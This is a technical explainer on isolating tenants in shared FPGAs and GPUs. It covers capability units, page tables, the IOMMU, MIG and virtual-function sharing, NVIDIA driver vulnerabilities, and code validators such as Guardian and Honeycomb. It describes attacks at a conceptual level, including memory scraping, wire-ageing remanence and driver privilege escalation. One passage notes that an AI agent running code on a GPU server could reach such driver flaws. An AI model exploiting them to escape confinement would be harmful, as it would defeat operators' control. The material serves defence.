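μShell controls the connections with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that grants a specific permission. An object capability lets one circuit communicate with another particular circuit. A memory capability permits reading or writing within a set range of addresses. An application can pass a capability on to one of its circuits, but cannot add permissions to it.

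The μShell OS, privileged software on the host, creates the capabilities, and a capability enforcement unit (CEU) next to each region enforces them. The CEUs are in the fixed part of the chip, so loading a new user circuit cannot alter them.

One of the paper's test applications produces digital signatures for data. It uses a hash circuit, which computes a short fingerprint of the data, followed by an RSA circuit, which performs the cryptographic signing. μShell links them like this:

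1. The application tells the μShell OS how data should flow, from an input buffer through the hash circuit and the RSA circuit to an output buffer.
2. The μShell OS checks this plan, assigns each circuit to a region, and loads any circuit that is not already on the chip.
3. It writes the permissions into registers in the CEUs. The hash circuit may read the input buffer and send data to the RSA circuit. The RSA circuit may receive data from the hash circuit and write to the output buffer.
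4. When the hash circuit sends its result, it supplies the number of one of its own output ports. Its CEU checks that the port has permission to send. It then creates a route ID containing the port number and the numbers of the sending and receiving regions.
5. A central switch uses the route ID to forward the data.
6. The RSA circuit's CEU identifies the sender from the route ID, checks that the RSA circuit may receive data from it, and passes the data on.

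Because the CEU creates the route ID, a circuit should not be able to pose as another region. Alveo's shell similarly builds PCIe packets for the user's circuit.

The link carries a stream of data and gives neither circuit access to the other's memory. Each circuit's memory requests go through its own CEU, which checks that the address is permitted and that the circuit may read or write there. The hash circuit therefore cannot read the output buffer, even though the two circuits belong to the same application and share a virtual address space.

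If a request fails a check, the CEU drops it and alerts the μShell OS. The CEU rejects forbidden memory requests before any DMA begins. The μShell OS otherwise takes no part in transfers after set-up, so the CEUs must enforce the limits on their own while the circuits run.

### What the μShell tests found

Chen and colleagues compared μShell with Coyote v2 on an Alveo U280, using five applications, each made up of two or three circuits. Coyote v2 ran each application as one combined circuit in a single region, while μShell gave each circuit its own region. μShell's throughput was 3.3% lower on average across the applications and three data sizes.

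Most of this loss seems to come from the links. When μShell also ran each application in a single region, throughput stayed within 1.4% of Coyote v2's, which suggests that the memory checks barely reduce throughput. With eight regions, the CEUs and the central switch use 6.6% of the chip's lookup tables. The switch accounts for most of that, and it grows roughly with the square of the number of regions because any region must be able to reach any other.

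μShell can save time when applications share parts. Loading a combined circuit on Coyote v2 took about 58 milliseconds, whereas updating a capability on μShell took 2 to 3 microseconds. The comparison assumes that every circuit the application needs is already on the chip.

Chen and colleagues tested μShell's scheduler under load by submitting 8, 12 or 16 application instances in quick succession. They report that the scheduler, which favours applications whose circuits are already loaded, cut reconfigurations by up to 79%. The paper's chart implies reductions of 75%, 71% and 84% for the three workloads, which doesn't exactly match the reported maximum.

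The test also emulated reconfiguration. Technical problems prevented the team from using Coyote v2's partial reconfiguration across several regions, so they placed all the circuits on the chip in advance. They treated four as active and added a measured delay whenever the scheduler would have loaded another. This is a reasonable way to compare schedulers, but it doesn't show that μShell can safely replace one tenant's circuit while its neighbours keep running.

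### What μShell leaves out

The μShell paper has no threat model, which is an explicit account of what an attacker can do and which parts the system trusts. The design clearly trusts the μShell OS, which creates every capability and writes it into the hardware. An attacker who took over the OS could grant any circuit access to any memory that μShell controls.

The evaluation covers speed, scheduling, deployment time, ease of programming and chip resources, but includes no test in which a circuit tries to exceed its permissions. The claim of isolation therefore depends on the design and on the assumption that the team built the CEUs correctly.

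Chen and colleagues also don't discuss malicious bitstreams. Developers upload their circuits to a registry, and the paper doesn't describe any inspection before the μShell OS loads them. A bitstream that wrote outside its region could bypass the CEUs by changing the fixed logic that contains them. μShell therefore still needs a confinement check like the one Alveo's compiler performs.

Other attacks work without sending any request that a CEU could refuse. Regions that share a memory chip can slow each other down, and the delays can reveal what a neighbouring region is doing. Chadalavada, Tambe and colleagues, in *Trusted Memory Access Monitoring (TMAM)*, propose a monitor in the shell that watches for suspicious memory access patterns. A circuit could also pass every placement check and still draw harmful amounts of power through the supply that all regions share. Gnad, Rapp and colleagues,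 in *Checking for Electrical Level Security Threats in Bitstreams for Multi-Tenant FPGAs*, call this route very hard to isolate.

μShell cannot pause a circuit partway through a run. It waits for the run to finish before it changes the permissions and lets another application use the region. The paper describes no time limit on this wait, so a circuit that never finished might occupy its region indefinitely.

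### Data left in memory

When one application replaces another, μShell clears the old capabilities and address translations. Clearing the circuit's internal data is harder because it may be spread over many registers and memory blocks. To clear it, μShell relies on reset features in high-level synthesis, which generates circuits from languages such as C++. μShell also limits sharing between applications to stateless circuits, which don't need data from earlier runs. Chen and colleagues don't explain how μShell would detect a circuit that its developer had mistakenly or dishonestly described as stateless.

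In *Memory Scraping Attack on Xilinx FPGAs*, Madabhushi, Kundu and Holcomb (2024) extracted private data left behind by programs that had already ended. Electronics For You's *When FPGAs Meet the Cloud*, announcing a talk by Madabhushi, now at AMD, summarises further experiments. On a public FPGA testbed, data could still be recovered about 20 minutes after a user had logged out. The researchers recovered recognisable images and references to ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, from memory attached to the FPGA.

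They also recovered a complete encryption key from block RAM, a type of memory inside the FPGA, after the circuit using it had finished. The attack worked on an Intel FPGA too, so the problem isn't limited to Xilinx chips.

In another experiment, the researchers used a debugging interface to read the memory of a running hypervisor and one of its virtual machines. This threatens isolation more directly because it bypasses the software that separates tenants. The announcement recommends strictly limiting access to such interfaces.

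An operator with one tenant per FPGA can wipe the whole device between rentals. If several tenants share an FPGA, cutting the power would interrupt all of them, and wiping all the memory could destroy data others are still using. The operating system may also have no record of which on-chip memory a tenant used.

The researchers address this with SCRUM, operating system kernel software that tracks a tenant's memory and clears only that memory when the tenant leaves. According to Electronics For You, SCRUM cleared up to 3 GB in under eight seconds in the worst case tested, using one processor core. The announcement doesn't specify whether SCRUM also clears block RAM, where the researchers found the encryption key.

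Customers sometimes want data to survive a change of circuit. AWS's technical reference *FpgaImage* includes a setting that shows whether an image supports data retention. Retention is presumably meant for a customer who loads several circuits during one rental, and an operator would still need to wipe the data before the next customer arrived.

### Traces that survive a wipe

Data can leave a physical trace that survives a complete digital wipe. A transistor that holds the same value for a long time becomes slightly slower, and the change depends on whether the value was 0 or 1. *Pentimento* (Drewes, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a later tenant could detect the difference on F1, Amazon's predecessor to F2.

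Drewes and colleagues held random values on 64 wires for 200 hours, then measured tiny changes in the wires' delays over the next 25 hours. The delays changed differently depending on whether a wire had held a 1 or a 0, which made it possible to work out the earlier values. They report that the technique works even after AWS's wipe.

The attack requires unusual conditions. The attacker must get the same physical FPGA as the victim and know exactly which wires carried the secret. The secret must also stay on those wires for a long time. The signal is faint. In a related F1 test, the delay of the shortest wires changed by at most 0.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), compared with 1 to 2 picoseconds on a new board in a laboratory oven.

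Many real secrets would be harder to recover than the ones in the experiment, because shorter wires produce a weaker signal. The shortest wires Drewes and colleagues tested had delays of 1,000 picoseconds. They also examined OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, and found that most of its sensitive wires have delays of only a few hundred picoseconds, though some have delays of almost 4,000.

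The traces fade slowly. In the laboratory, wires that had held a 1 took 30 to 50 hours to return to their original state after the team reversed their values, and those that had held a 0 took more than 200 hours. Leaving an FPGA unused between tenants might therefore reduce the risk, but operators would lose days of rental income. Tenants could probably protect themselves more cheaply by not keeping a secret on the same wires for days.

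Drewes and colleagues notified AWS in July 2022 and Xilinx the following month. AWS later scheduled F1's retirement for 20 December 2025. The experiments don't establish how strong the effect is on F2, but this kind of wear occurs in modern transistors generally.

The technique can reveal a previous tenant's data, but it gives the attacker no control over the hardware. It works only on parts of the chip that a customer's circuit can occupy, so it does not work on the AWS shell.

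## How GPUs confine user code and how hosts limit GPU memory access

Tenants supply a GPU only with programs, called GPU kernels, which run on its fixed circuits. A GPU therefore has no equivalent of an FPGA's user region and needs no shell to guard one. Instead, the boundary separates GPU kernels from three privileged parts: the kernel driver on the host, the GPU System Processor (GSP) with its firmware, and the GPU's memory management unit.

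### What each part may do

Lin and colleagues describe how NVIDIA GPUs divide power among the parts:

| Part | Where it runs | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel | GPU compute units | Compute, and read or write memory in its own address space |
| User-space driver | Host, inside the application | Queue work, and ask the kernel driver for memory |
| Kernel driver | Host, inside the operating system's core | Allocate GPU memory, write page tables, switch between programs, issue control commands |
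| GSP and its firmware | GPU | Start the GPU, manage its resources and configure it |
| Memory management unit | GPU | Translate the addresses GPU kernels use, and block accesses that the page tables do not permit |

The page tables list the memory each program may use, and the memory management unit applies their entries without checking whether they are correct. An attacker who can trick the kernel driver into writing a wrong entry therefore does not need to bypass the memory management unit.

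On NVIDIA's H100, the GSP communicates only with the kernel driver, so a GPU kernel cannot directly send it commands to reconfigure the chip. To gain hardware control, a GPU kernel would probably have to change data in memory that the driver or the GSP acts on. Much of a GPU's protection therefore consists of checks on memory addresses.

### How the GPU translates an address

A GPU kernel uses virtual addresses, which have meaning only within its own program. Each program has a GPU context with its own address space and page tables. *Concepts*, a chapter of NVIDIA's guide to partitioning GPUs, compares a context to a process on a CPU.

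Suppose a GPU kernel tries to write to virtual address 20,580, in memory divided into pages of 4,096 bytes (4 KB). In simplified form, the memory management unit does the following:

1. It splits the address into a page number and an offset, the position within the page. Since 20,580 = 5 × 4,096 + 100, the address is in page 5 at offset 100.
2. It looks up the entry for page 5 in this program's page table. The entry contains the number of a physical page, called a frame. In this example it is frame 9.
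3. It checks the entry's permission bits. The read-only bit is off, so the program may write to the page. The privilege bit is also off, so the page is not reserved for privileged use.
4. It checks the aperture, two bits that show whether the frame is in the GPU's memory or the host's. Here they indicate the GPU's memory.
5. It joins the frame number to the offset. The write goes to physical address 9 × 4,096 + 100 = 36,964.

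Another program can also use address 20,580, but its own table might map page 5 to frame 30, giving physical address 122,980. Neither program can reach the other's frame, because none of its virtual addresses map there. The access would fail at step 2 if the table had no valid entry for page 5, and the unit would block the write at step 3 if the page were read-only.

Real page tables have more levels. According to Lin and colleagues, NVIDIA's have four or five, and each entry above the last level points to a table at the next. An entry in a last-level table holds 8 bits of flags followed by a 46-bit frame number. Combined with the 12-bit offset within a 4 KB page, the frame number gives a 58-bit physical address, enough to cover far more memory than any GPU has.

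NVIDIA's driver uses 2 MB pages where it can, which keeps the page tables small. Mapping all 288 GB of memory on one DGX B300 GPU would take about 140,000 entries with 2 MB pages, instead of more than 70 million with 4 KB pages. The drawback is that one wrong entry exposes 2 MB of memory.

The kernel driver still manages memory while a program runs, even though it no longer handles work submission. Unified virtual memory gives the host and the GPU one shared set of addresses, and the driver moves pages between them as each side needs the data. When GPU memory fills up, the driver moves the pages that have gone unused the longest back to the host. Each move changes the page tables, so the driver must keep writing correct entries for as long as the program runs.

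NVIDIA GPUs store page tables in GPU memory, on the same chips as the tenants' data. Ordinary GPU kernels are kept out of the tables only because the driver maps no program's addresses to them. Those mappings are stored in the tables themselves, so the protection depends on the entries being correct. One wrong entry pointing to a page table would let a program rewrite its own permissions, and a flipped bit in memory can produce such an entry.

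### What the IOMMU blocks

If the aperture in step 4 had indicated host memory, the GPU would have sent the write across the PCIe link by DMA, and the host's IOMMU would have checked it against its own tables. The host's operating system or hypervisor sets up those tables, so a mistake in the GPU's page tables doesn't automatically give the GPU access to all of the host's memory.

The IOMMU allows or blocks each request based on its address and whether it is a read or a write. For example, the host might allow the GPU to write messages for the driver to a 16 KB buffer at addresses 40,960 to 57,343.

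The GPU tries to write to address 81,920, which is outside the buffer and holds another program's data. The IOMMU finds no permission for that address and blocks the write, so the data stays unchanged even if an attacker controls the entire GPU.

The GPU writes 5,000 to address 45,056, inside the buffer, where the driver expects the number of a completed job. The IOMMU allows the write because the address is permitted. The driver's list holds only 64 jobs, so if the driver looks up job 5,000 without checking the number, it reads or writes kernel memory far beyond the end of the list.

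The IOMMU cannot stop that last step, because the host's own processor makes the access. The driver must therefore treat every value it reads from the buffer as possibly hostile. It should copy each value before checking it and use only the copy, because the GPU could otherwise change the original between the check and the use.

Lin and colleagues showed that this limit matters in practice. On an RTX A6000 with ECC off, an attacker who already controlled the GPU's memory corrupted data that the driver used without enough checking, and thereby gained root access to the host despite an active IOMMU.

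### Whole GPUs and the links between them

In GPU passthrough, an operator gives a virtual machine a whole GPU. According to Red Hat, the hypervisor then uses the IOMMU to restrict the GPU to that virtual machine's memory.

With passthrough, the kernel driver runs inside the tenant's virtual machine, so a bad value from the GPU that triggers a driver flaw corrupts the tenant's operating system instead of the host's. To reach the host, the attacker would still have to get past the IOMMU and the hypervisor.

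But the tenant also controls the kernel driver, as on a bare-metal server, and can use it to issue control commands to the GPU. Compared with a shared driver, this arrangement protects the host's memory better but leaves the GPU's settings more exposed.

The IOMMU also covers only traffic that reaches the host. Large servers connect their GPUs directly to one another with fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink, and data on those links need not pass through the host. Red Hat warns that GPUs assigned to different tenants may still be able to communicate if they share a set of links. The operator therefore also has to divide the links into separate groups. In a server with eight GPUs, for instance, two tenants might each receive four GPUs that can exchange data only among themselves.

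The software that assigns GPUs to jobs must account for these groups. If it gave one tenant GPUs from both groups, the job would run slowly because its two halves could not communicate over the fast links. Red Hat says most failures in shared GPU systems come from this kind of mismatch between layers, though it gives no figures.

### Four ways to share one GPU

Many jobs need less than a whole GPU, so operators often run several on one chip. The table summarises what vendors promise for each sharing method in their current documentation.

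| Method | Memory | Compute | Faults | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing between programs | Separate address spaces, no limit on how much each program uses | Programs take turns | Documentation conflicts | One host driver for everyone |
| Concurrent processes (NVIDIA's MPS) | Separate address spaces, optional limit on use | Programs run at once on shared units | A fatal fault reaches every program on the GPU | One host driver and one MPS server |
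| Hardware partitions (NVIDIA's MIG) | Reserved memory, cache and bandwidth | Reserved compute units | Confined to the partition | One host driver, unless combined with virtual GPUs |
| Virtual functions | Separate memory space for each virtual machine | Turns or partitions, depending on the product | The host can reset one function on some products | A host driver for the whole GPU and a limited driver in each virtual machine |

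None of these methods is meant to let a GPU kernel control the hardware. They differ in how much one tenant can disturb another and in how much privileged software the tenants share.

With the first three methods, if all the programs share one operating system, the GPU normally appears to the host as one PCIe device, so the IOMMU applies the same permissions to every program's traffic. If the IOMMU allows the GPU to fill a buffer for one tenant, it doesn't block another tenant's GPU kernel from accessing that buffer. Only the GPU's own page tables prevent that access.

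### Taking turns

In time-slicing, the GPU runs one program for a moment, saves its state and switches to the next. NVIDIA documents this method for Kubernetes, a system that manages large numbers of containers (packaged programs that share one operating system). Its guide, *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, states that the shares of a GPU have no memory or fault isolation from each other. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE*, however, states that time-slicing isolates address spaces and errors in software.

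Google Cloud's and NVIDIA's descriptions of memory probably refer to different things. Each program has its own context, so one program shouldn't be able to read another's data. But Google Cloud also says that nothing limits how much memory each program takes. One tenant could leave the others with no GPU memory, which may be what NVIDIA means by a lack of memory isolation.

The conflict over faults is harder to resolve. NVIDIA lists fault isolation as a property of a GPU context in its partitioning guide but denies it in its time-slicing guide. In *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads*, it also warns that one container running out of memory may affect the others. An operator with hostile tenants should assume that a fault can spread between them.

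Time-slicing doesn't share the GPU fairly between tenants, because the GPU divides time equally among processes and NVIDIA doesn't limit how many processes each container runs. If one tenant runs nine processes and another runs one, the first should receive about 90% of the time.

### Running at the same time

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets GPU kernels from several programs run simultaneously, so that small jobs can use idle compute units. A server process on the host manages the programs' access to the GPU. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* says that each program has a fully isolated address space, and that administrators can cap each program's memory and compute threads.

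The protection against faults is much weaker. NVIDIA gives an example with three GPUs and four programs:

| Program | GPUs it uses | After program A causes a fatal fault on GPU 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Must exit |
| B | 0 and 1 | Must exit |
| C | 1 | Must exit |
| D | 2 | Keeps running |

Program C shares no GPU with program A, but each shares one with program B, so the fault also reaches C. The MPS server accepts no new programs until A, B and C have exited, and then rebuilds their GPUs' contexts. NVIDIA leaves it to each affected program to exit. A hostile program could presumably crash the other programs and then, by not exiting, keep the GPUs out of service until an administrator killed it.

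MPS normally serves one user at a time while the others wait. An optional mode lets different users connect to the same server, but NVIDIA says it removes the isolation between them. MPS is therefore best suited to programs from one owner that work on the same task. It separates their data well enough to contain ordinary programming errors, but a tenant who wanted to interrupt other tenants' work could easily do so.

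### Hardware partitions

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU's hardware into partitions. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the feature, each partition has its own route through the memory system, including cache banks, memory controllers and connections to the memory chips. A program that floods its own memory with requests should therefore not slow down programs in other partitions.

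MIG divides NVIDIA's 40 GB A100 GPU, for example, into eight memory slices of 5 GB and seven compute slices. A small partition gets one of each, and a larger one might get four memory slices and three compute slices. The chip can hold at most seven partitions, so seven small ones leave 5 GB unused. Four partitions with 10 GB each use all the memory but only four of the seven compute slices.

An administrator can divide a partition's compute slices further into compute instances, which have their own compute units but share the partition's memory and copy engines. A cloud operator who wants MIG's full memory separation between two tenants therefore has to give them separate partitions.

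NVIDIA lists memory protection for both MPS and MIG, but error isolation and guaranteed memory bandwidth only for MIG. In its own cloud, Microsoft manages MIG for customers and recommends it for production work, while customers who want time-slicing or MPS have to set them up themselves. However, MIG is less flexible, because NVIDIA allows administrators to change the partitions only when they are idle, and Microsoft's customers have to rebuild the affected group of servers to change them.

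Red Hat notes that MIG partitions share the GPU driver, and that a firmware fault can affect every tenant on the same hardware. MIG mainly strengthens the boundary between one GPU kernel and another. If a tenant exploits a flaw in the shared kernel driver, the attack takes place on the host, where the GPU's partitions offer no protection.

### Virtual functions

The SR-IOV standard lets one PCIe device present a physical function, which has full control, and several virtual functions, which have less. Virtual functions can give each tenant a separate driver. Denneman (2023), in *VSphere ML Accelerator Spectrum Deep Dive*, explains that the physical function, which starts and configures the GPU and allocates memory, does not belong to any virtual machine. Each virtual function has its own configuration space and IOMMU protection.

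This design resembles the Alveo card's split between a management function and a user function, but it has many user-side functions instead of one. Each virtual function has its own PCIe identity, so the IOMMU can apply different permissions to each tenant's traffic.

AMD's *Getting started with Virtualization* describes virtualization on the company's data-centre GPUs, including the MI300X and MI355X. The host runs a driver for the physical function, and each virtual machine runs its own driver for a virtual function. Every virtual machine has separate memory space, interrupts and DMA streams, and communicates directly with the GPU with little hypervisor involvement.

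The host driver keeps most of the hardware control. According to AMD's *GIM*, the description on the driver's public code page, the driver configures the virtual functions, schedules them on the GPU, detects hangs and resets individual functions. If one tenant's work hangs, the host can therefore try to reset only that tenant's function. AMD also lists a "hand shake" between the physical and virtual functions, so the host driver has to process at least some messages from drivers that a tenant may have modified. The mailbox on an Alveo card creates the same weakness.

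NVIDIA adds another layer of software. NVIDIA's *Overview* of its virtual GPUs describes a Virtual GPU Manager, which runs in the hypervisor and presents one physical GPU as several virtual ones. Each virtual GPU has a fixed amount of memory, reserved until the operator removes it. NVIDIA offers three modes:

- In **time-sliced** mode, virtual machines take turns on the whole GPU.
- In **MIG-backed** mode, each virtual machine has its own hardware partition, and they run at the same time.
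- In **time-sliced, MIG-backed** mode, several virtual machines take turns within one partition. Only two models of RTX PRO Blackwell GPU support this.

NVIDIA says the first two modes provide strong hardware isolation of memory and faults. It describes time-slicing between containers very differently, even though workloads take turns on the GPU under both methods. Unlike a time-sliced container, a virtual GPU has reserved memory and its own driver inside the virtual machine. "Time-sliced" describes only how the GPU schedules work, so an operator has to check what else separates the tenants.

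Red Hat concludes that SR-IOV separates drivers more completely than MIG but uses more resources. The MIG-backed mode combines the two and seems the strongest choice when unrelated tenants must share a GPU. NVIDIA still calls sharing a server between tenants "inherently less secure" and advises operators to give each server to a single tenant where possible.

### The driver as an attack surface

All of these methods except passthrough, which moves the kernel driver into the tenant's virtual machine, depend on privileged host software. This software is a large part of the trusted computing base. A mistake in how the kernel driver handles memory, page tables or command queues could weaken the separation between tenants. The driver also has to respond to requests from unprivileged programs, which have no other way to obtain GPU memory.

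NVIDIA's recent security notices include flaws in just this kind of code. In May 2026 the company fixed 14 vulnerabilities, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. They affected software for products ranging from GeForce gaming cards to Tesla data-centre GPUs. Several notices from 2025 and 2026 bear directly on isolation:

| Vulnerability | Affected part | What an attacker might do | Severity (out of 10) |
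|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24187 | Linux driver | Run code and gain privileges | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-24190 | Driver's kernel layer | Reach GPU resources improperly, run code and gain privileges | 7.8 |
| CVE-2025-23277 | Kernel driver | Access memory outside the permitted range | 7.3 |
| CVE-2026-24201 | Virtual GPU Manager | Tamper with data, read it or cause a crash | 5.8 |
| CVE-2025-23284 | Virtual GPU Manager | Run code from a malicious virtual machine | Not given |
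| CVE-2025-23285 | Virtual GPU Manager | Reach global resources from a virtual machine and interrupt service | Not given |

The most severe flaw, which the UAE Cyber Security Council described in an advisory, is a use-after-free. Software keeps using memory after releasing it, when that memory may already hold something else. An attacker who can influence the new contents may be able to take control of the software.

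secualive.jp's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026), a Japanese copy of the public record, shows how little access an attacker would need to exploit the flaw in the kernel layer. The attacker has to be able to run a program on the machine, but needs only low privileges and no help from another user. Someone typing questions to a chatbot doesn't have that access. An AI agent that can run its own programs on a GPU server does, and so does a tenant in a container.

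The severity scores don't account for how an operator has configured the server. A serious flaw in a kernel driver that containers share could expose the host and every tenant, whereas passthrough would mostly confine the damage to one tenant's virtual machine.

Flaws in the Virtual GPU Manager can matter more to a cloud operator, despite their lower scores, because the manager is supposed to stay secure even when a virtual machine is hostile. According to a record published by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, a malicious virtual machine could overflow a buffer in the manager and possibly run code there, which could take the attacker from a tenant's virtual machine into the host's privileged software. Another manager flaw listed by GCVE gave virtual machines access to resources that should have been off limits to them, but its only stated effect was interrupted service. According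 to secualive.jp's *CVE-2026-24201* (2026), the 2026 flaw is harder to exploit than the one in the kernel layer, and its listed effects do not include running code.

The notices describe possible attacks, and none shows that a tenant has escaped. CISA's assessments of the three flaws from 2025, which GCVE reproduces, recorded no known exploitation. NVIDIA has released fixes, so an up-to-date server should be safe from these flaws. But the company had to fix errors in the same privileged software in both 2025 and 2026, so more probably remain.

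Updates can be difficult when tenants share a driver. Red Hat gives the example of one tenant who needs version 560 for its new features and another who needs version 550 for compatibility. If both use the same host operating system, they must run the same version. Delaying an update for one tenant therefore leaves all of them exposed to known flaws. Separate virtual machines let each tenant update its own driver, although the operator still has to update the software on the host.

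Operators can also reduce how many requests untrusted programs send to the driver. A service could accept GPU kernels from users or AI models but launch them from its own host program, so the untrusted code never calls the driver directly. A hostile GPU kernel would then have fewer ways to reach a flaw such as CVE-2026-24190 than a tenant who can run any program on the host. The GPU kernels would still need to be confined on the GPU, and inspecting their code beforehand could catch only some of the dangerous ones.

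## Why workloads not known in advance are hard to check

An operator can protect hardware control from an unfamiliar workload through inspection or confinement. Inspection means examining the workload before it runs and refusing to run it if it could do harm. Confinement means running the workload within limits that hold no matter what it does. A GPU's page tables and an FPGA's bus firewalls are meant to provide such limits.

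Inspection adds little overhead once the workload is running, and it can sometimes catch harm that doesn't involve crossing a barrier. But the inspector has to anticipate everything the workload might do. Confinement doesn't require this, although its designers have to anticipate every route that needs a barrier.

The most useful thing to know in advance about a GPU kernel is which memory it will access, because altering privileged data is its most likely way to gain control of the hardware. A proof that the kernel accesses only its own data would rule that out.

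### What no checker can decide

No program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it is safe to run. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the same limit applies to every behavioural property, meaning a property of what a program computes rather than how its code looks. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either every program has or none has. For example, a checker can't always tell whether a program will ever reach a particular instruction, even though it can easily tell whether the file contains that instruction.

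Rice's theorem concerns the results that programs compute. A similar argument covers memory access:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever write outside its own memory.
2. Take any program P whose own writes are harmless, and build a new program that runs P and then writes outside its memory.
3. The new program breaks the rule only if P eventually finishes.
4. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

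These proofs assume unlimited memory. A real GPU has a finite number of possible states, so a checker could try them all in principle, but not in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

A conservative checker gets around the problem by accepting only programs it can prove safe. If it works correctly, it never accepts a dangerous program, but it does reject some safe ones. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit for GPU code. Proving that complicated memory accesses stay in bounds is undecidable in general, and the paper's tool cannot verify some correct programs even with hints. How practical a conservative checker is depends on how many useful programs it rejects.

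### An index the checker can predict and one it cannot

Suppose a GPU kernel runs as 128 blocks of 256 threads. Each thread writes one number to an array with 32,768 positions, numbered from 0 to 32,767.

In one version of the kernel, each thread calculates its position as its block number times 256 plus its thread number. Block numbers run from 0 to 127 and thread numbers from 0 to 255, so positions run from 0 to 127 × 256 + 255 = 32,767. Every write is inside the array, whatever data the kernel processes.

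The proof depends on the number of threads and the size of the array, so someone has to confirm both when the kernel starts. Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs*, found a fluid simulation whose threads could run past the end of an array. The program always started 256 threads per block, but the array's size depended on the user's settings. With two of those settings at 1, the array had 24 positions, while the threads used positions up to 255.

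In another version of the kernel, each thread reads its position from a list in memory. If the list holds 32-bit numbers, a position could be anything up to 4,294,967,295. The kernel may be safe with the lists its author had in mind, but the code doesn't show that. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a program that reads the numbers of neighbouring points from a graph supplied by the user and goes out of bounds if the graph is malformed.

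A conservative checker has to reject this version. The programmer can fix it by adding a run-time check that lets a thread write only if its position is below 32,768. The checker can then prove the write safe without knowing anything about the list.

Ordinary testing is a poor substitute for such proofs, because a test reveals a bad access only if the chosen input triggers it. Ghosh and colleagues built a tool that compares the size of each array with the positions a kernel might access. In 20 programs, it found 45 out-of-bounds errors that NVIDIA's run-time checking tool missed, and it raised no false alarms. The tool needs the source code for both the host and the GPU, and it is designed to find honest mistakes, so this result is weak evidence that it would catch bad accesses that someone hid deliberately.

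### Confining every memory access

If a few run-time checks make some kernels safe, an operator could add a check to every memory access and skip the analysis. *Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) does this for tenants whose GPU kernels run at the same time in a single address space, where page tables do not separate the tenants.

Guardian gives each tenant one continuous partition of GPU memory and rewrites the tenant's kernels before they run. Each partition's size is a power of two, so two added instructions are enough to keep an address inside it. In a tiny partition that covers 4,096 bytes from address 8,192, for example, the instructions keep the address's position within a 4,096-byte block and replace the rest with the partition's starting point. Address 9,000 is already inside, so it stays the same, while address 20,580 becomes 8,292. A stray write may spoil the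 tenant's own results, but it can't reach another tenant's data.

In tests with the machine-learning frameworks Caffe and PyTorch, this protection added 4% to 12% to the running time, with an average of 9%. An alternative that compared each address with the partition's limits was about 1.7 times slower than running without protection.

Guardian treats every kernel as unsafe, so the operator doesn't need to know anything about the code in advance. Applications can't call the GPU directly, and a separate manager process does so for them. The GPU driver, the manager and the program that rewrites the kernels all have to work correctly. Pavlidakis and colleagues leave out some kinds of memory, including the unified memory that the host and GPU share, and they don't try to stop a tenant from monopolizing the GPU.

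### Honeycomb

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, OSDI 2023) moves most of the checking to when a program loads. A validator examines each GPU kernel's finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

The validator accepts a kernel only if it can establish three things:

- The kernel never reads a register before something has set its value.
- Every memory access stays within a region where the kernel has permission for it.
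- Every jump leads to a fixed, valid point in the code.

Honeycomb's validator rejects self-modifying code and jumps to calculated destinations, since either could make the running program differ from the one it examined. Honeycomb also keeps the code in memory that the kernel cannot write to.

To check a memory access, the validator works out a formula for the address, like the one in the 256-thread example, and calculates the highest and lowest possible addresses. Some numbers in the formula, such as the array's location, are unknown until launch, so the developer supplies conditions they must meet, and Honeycomb checks these each time the kernel starts. If a condition isn't met, the launch fails, so an attacker gains nothing by supplying false ones. For a matrix multiplication, these checks involved 41 comparisons and took about 0.04 microseconds.

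The validator rejects some safe code. In one case, the compiler turned a simple subtraction into a single bitwise instruction that the validator couldn't interpret, so the team had to rewrite the kernel. A more powerful validator would accept more programs, but it would also contain more code that might be wrong. Mai and colleagues decided against a theorem prover for this reason, noting that one popular prover has about 525,000 lines of code.

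#### What Honeycomb trusts

Honeycomb has about 82,000 lines of trusted code, including about 12,300 in the validator. The trusted code also includes two security monitors. One, in the application's virtual machine, lets only validated kernels start. The other sits between the GPU and its driver. It prevents the driver from mapping one application's private memory into another's and prevents applications from accessing the page tables.

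As a result, Honeycomb's security doesn't depend on the operating system or the GPU driver. The relevant parts of Linux alone have about 1.5 million lines of code. While modelling how the driver should start the GPU, the team found five bugs in AMD's driver, and Linux now includes fixes for them. But Honeycomb's security still depends on the GPU itself, its firmware and the processor features that protect virtual machines.

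#### What it costs

Mai and colleagues tested 23 applications on an AMD RX6900XT, a consumer graphics card. The number of run-time checks they had to add varied with the kind of program:

| Program | Memory instructions | Run-time checks added | Launch conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (recognising images) | 1,531 | 0 | 443 |
| BERT (running a language model) | 1,768 | 0 | 181 |
| NanoGPT (training a language model) | 7,202 | 44 | 1,529 |
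| Sparse matrix multiplication | 9 | 5 | 9 |

BERT ran 2% slower than on an ordinary system, and NanoGPT showed no slowdown. Both spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which accesses memory in a very regular pattern. NanoGPT needed checks because its training includes a sorting step that reads positions from memory, but this step took less than 0.02% of the running time. Validating all of NanoGPT's kernels took 162 milliseconds and happened only once, when the program loaded.

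Other programs slowed down more. An image-processing program took 27% longer, mainly because of Honeycomb's simpler driver. Run-time checks added 19% to the running time of a molecular simulation, nearly all of it from one check in an inner loop. Moving that check out of the loop removed the slowdown, but the validator can't yet verify the improved version.

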